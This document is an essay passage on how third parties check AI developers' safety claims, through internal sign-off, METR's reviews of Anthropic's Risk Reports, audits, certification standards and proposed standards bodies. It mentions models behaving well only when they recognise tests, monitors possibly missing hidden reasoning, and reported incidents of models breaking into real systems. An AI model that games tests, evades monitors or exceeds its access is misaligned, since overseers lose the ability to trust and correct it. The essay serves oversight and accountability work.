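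## Who checks whether a level has been met

If California sued Northmere for falsely claiming to meet SL3, the court would need evidence from someone who had examined the company's security. At present, that person would probably work for Northmere. Outsiders have gained more access to some developers since 2025, especially to Anthropic, whose policy provides for several kinds of check. These checks differ in what the checker can see and how freely the checker can disagree.

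### Internal sign-off

At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft each Risk Report. Other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

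Insiders can examine unreleased models, raw logs and known security weaknesses. Outsiders can infer from their approval that the company's leaders accept the argument, but not whether the leaders would have accepted it if no product had been waiting for release. To make disagreement easier, Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and to someone other than the officer who runs the policy. The board receives a quarterly update on these reports.

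A company can approve its own safeguards even when they have a large gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard allowed different safeguards for trusted users, so the gap may not have violated it. But anyone who thought ASL-3 meant filters on every conversation was wrong for those eleven months, and could find out only when Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026.

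### A published argument

A developer that publishes its reasoning lets anyone look for mistakes in it. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic divides its case about misaligned models into eight claims. One is that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims about its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately harmful training, how it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

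A reader can use this structure to ask whether the pieces of evidence are independent. If two checks each miss a badly misaligned model 20 percent of the time and fail independently, both miss it 4 percent of the time. But if the model gets past both by behaving well whenever it recognises a test, the checks fail together, and both miss it 20 percent of the time.

Readers can raise this objection without confidential data, but they cannot tell whether Anthropic ran the checks as described or left out its worst results. The report also includes a review by Claude, which may catch errors but adds little independence, since the report assesses Anthropic's models.

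### Review of procedure

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether the company followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The third party might check whether Anthropic published a Risk Report on time or obtained the trust's approval for an outside reviewer. The policy limits this review to procedure, so the review does not cover whether the models are safe.

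Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy illustrates the difference. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, changed the tasks in an autonomy test without updating the policy, and left basic techniques out of some tests, such as letting the model reason step by step. It judged that the risk was low. The late evaluations were the clearest breach, but the missing techniques could have mattered more, because a poorly prompted model may seem less dangerous than it is. A procedural reviewer could spot the omission if the rules named the techniques, but estimating how much ability the tests had missed would take an expert in testing.

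Two reviewers checking whether a company followed the required steps should usually reach the same answer, so this kind of review is easy to repeat. But a company can follow every step and still approve a bad argument.

### Outside review of the argument

Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". A highly capable model is one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic itself decides whether a model has done so. Redactions are significant if they prevent readers from meaningfully judging whether they agree with the report's conclusions. The trust can also request a review of any report, in public or private, but according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so for the August report.

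Anthropic chooses the reviewer after consulting its board, and the trust must approve the choice. Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous abilities and should have reasons to be candid. Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. The reviewing organisation, the people who conduct the review and everyone above them in the organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. These people also may not be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at Anthropic.

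The reviewer sees almost the whole report, because Anthropic may withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewer assesses whether the report contains enough information, how sound its reasoning is, where it is wrong and how the company could reduce the risk further. The reviewer also judges whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable, and can publish anything except confidential information.

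Anthropic must send the reviewer the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it. The two executives approve a report before it goes to the board, so the reviewer's comments may arrive more than a month after that approval. Anthropic intends to work towards having outside reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report.

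The reviews published so far went beyond this minimum. The first was METR's independent review of a practice report, which was published in October 2025 with the report and an internal critique. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned models contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. For its review, METR read the unredacted report and a draft of the internal critique, and interviewed key employees. METR (2026) later reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed with its risk assessment.

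METR was more critical of the February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, its questions were poorly framed and its answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

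METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A reviewer can therefore find that a company has failed to prove its case and still think the model is safe. Whether the company passes depends on whether the review is supposed to judge the company's case or the model's safety.

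METR published two reviews of the August report, on different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarises it as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low. Anthropic made no redactions, but it could have vetoed publication. Even an unused veto weakens a favourable review, because readers cannot know whether the company would have allowed an unfavourable one to be published.

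### Audit with access

An auditor with enough access can look for evidence that the company left out of its argument. For the second review, METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks and interviewed employees. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, nearly four months after the date Anthropic's report covered.

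The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range about 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

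Anthropic's threshold for automated research also involves a doubling of the pace of progress. METR's range includes values above and below a doubling, so even an auditor with exceptional access could not determine by measurement alone whether the threshold had been met. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it probably had been. If Anthropic agreed, it would have to obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covered those models. Anthropic's own judgment on a disputed question therefore determines whether it must obtain that review.

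Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he explains that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement.

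METR has fairly good grounds for asking to be trusted. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its work. But companies give it access to models and let it use them for free, and it could do much less if they stopped.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access close to that of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without prior approval, with limited redactions for matters such as customer data. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer and will spend most of their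 time keeping up with its documents.

A small team can find common problems much more easily than rare ones. If a filter is off for one chat in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 chats, drawn from every kind of chat, has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much rarer problem. A search of about 481 million transcripts found four incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into real systems. If each took up one transcript, a random sample of a million would have had less than a 1 percent chance of including any of them.

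Giving an outside auditor access can help even before the auditor reads anything. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents, and staff found the overlooked transcripts while assembling material for METR.

An audit that covers several developers could also help readers compare them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If one auditor asks every company the same questions, each company will find it harder to choose a standard that suits it.

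Anthropic plans three tiers of outside evaluator, which differ in access and in whether the evaluator needs permission to publish, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general scale. Its "AI Assurance Levels" run from time-limited audits to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. These levels grade the audit rather than the safeguards, so a developer with weak safeguards could still have a high assurance level. Readers would need to know both the safety level and the assurance level.

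### What a certificate would need

A certifier has to reach a result that another certifier could reproduce, so it needs fixed criteria and repeatable tests. It also needs a rule for when the certificate expires. Somebody has to accredit the certifiers, or a developer could hire the most lenient one.

Under ISO/IEC's draft guidance on designing such schemes for AI, now numbered 42007, designers should define what they are certifying, the requirements and the method of assessment. The June 2024 draft has chapters on appeals, software updates and surveillance after certification. It also lists 25 properties that a scheme could cover, from accuracy to verifiability. Some commenters thought that assessing all of them would take far too long, and the drafters expected early schemes to choose only a few. The document will explain how to build a scheme, but somebody else will have to write the criteria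 for a level such as ASL-3.

Criteria for AI levels keep changing. Anthropic introduced its current threshold for automated research in February 2026 and revised it in April and July. The first wording could have meant either that AI progress doubled or that researchers' productivity doubled, which are very different conditions. In July, the company acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". A certificate would therefore have to state which version of the criteria the model was assessed against.

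Test results also go out of date as attack methods improve. Suppose an assessor makes 3,000 independent attempts to get forbidden help from a model and all of them fail. The assessor can then be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one such attempt in 1,000 would succeed, but only if later attackers use similar methods. Anthropic's automated system for finding jailbreaks already outperforms human bounty hunters, so a model that passed a test by human experts might fail against the next automated tool.

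Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as some Volkswagen diesel cars did. The company programmed them to detect official emissions tests, and they passed while polluting far more on the road. Regulators could catch this by testing cars in ordinary traffic. Someone assessing an AI model can similarly study records of its real use, but those records will rarely include the extreme situations that matter most.

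Finally, models are becoming too capable for existing tests to measure precisely. METR estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of that model, with a 95 percent range of 8.5 to 55 hours. If a safety level began at 24 hours, an assessor could not tell from this result whether the model had reached it.

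The EU's AI Act set rules before the means of checking compliance were in place. In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted amendments to the Act. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives delays in standards and in national systems for conformity assessment as reasons why compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

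### Certifying the process first

Some certificates are still possible despite these difficulties. Other industries certified how companies work long before they could measure the result. Safety engineers already assess software this way under IEC 61508, and certifiers assess companies' systems for managing quality and information security. There is also an international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001.

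An AI developer could start the same way. A certifier could confirm that filters run on every product, that staff investigate alarms within the promised time, and that the developer tests each new model before internal use. Checking that the filters covered every product might have revealed the contractors' chats months earlier. These checks don't require agreement on how dangerous the model is.

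ISO/IEC's drafters disagreed about how much weight such certificates deserve. Some thought it best to certify both the AI system and the way its developer manages it. Others objected that companies set their own objectives and assess their own risks under a management standard, and may aim lower than the public expects. This objection is strong for safety levels because a certified process could include a bad test that staff carry out perfectly. A process certificate is still worth having if it clearly states that nobody has certified the level itself.

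### The proposed standards body and audit bills

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. He proposed a body led by the United States and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that oversees American brokers. Such a body could solve the problem of each developer choosing its own tests. But if the developers paid for it and appointed its leaders, they might keep the tests easy.

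Elon Musk suggested instead that leading American and Chinese companies test each other's models. Rivals have the skill and a motive to find faults, but they might also exaggerate those faults, or go easy on each other if each expects leniency in return.

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points to Euro NCAP as a precedent for a voluntary scheme. Euro NCAP has published independent crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997, and manufacturers take part although they don't have to. A crash test is much easier to standardise than a test for misaligned behaviour, but a similar body for AI could begin with safeguards that assessors already know how to check.

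A bipartisan US House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require leading developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI supports it. Anthropic drafted its own bill, which leaked. thezvi calls Anthropic's bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and doubts that it would be clearly better than no bill, because it would override so much state law.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. She also wants measurement standards, a way to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix the faults and clear rules about who is responsible. Without a duty to fix faults, a company could publish a critical audit and release the model anyway.

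All these plans need more qualified assessors. Ziosi argues that California will have to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and assess companies. AI companies can also easily hire away independent experts. Since working on that report, one member of its writing group has joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

### From a promised level to a checked one

A developer could start moving towards certification in stages before every test exists. Northmere might use the following schedule for SL3, its target for protecting model weights.

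| Date | What Northmere publishes | Who checks | What readers can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | The target, the measures it still lacks, and a date for each | An outside engineer judges whether the plan is plausible | Northmere has a serious plan |
| July 2027 | The measures now in place and the remaining gaps | A third party inspects those measures | The inspected measures exist |
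| January 2028 | A claim to meet SL3, with its evidence | Auditors with full access, and a team that attacks the system | Independent experts found the claim sound on that date |
| July 2028 | A certificate covering the measures with settled tests | An accredited certifier | Those measures met the criteria, until the certificate expires |

Northmere should set the dates of the outside checks in advance, so that they do not depend on its own judgement of whether a model has crossed a threshold. An outside body should keep every version of the list of gaps, so that Northmere cannot quietly delete one. If Northmere misses a date, it should lose its current status until it closes the gap, much as a defence contractor's conditional status expires. The certificate might last a year, but it should end sooner if Northmere opens a new computing cluster or a new kind of attack defeats a certified measure.

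Some gaps will have no accepted test. For example, nobody may know how to measure whether Northmere's monitors would catch a model that hides its reasoning. Northmere could list this as an open question, publish the evidence it has, and give a date for its next report instead of promising a solution. Karnofsky suggested in 2024 that critics should focus less on early frameworks' lack of rigour and more on whether developers list such questions and eventually resolve them.
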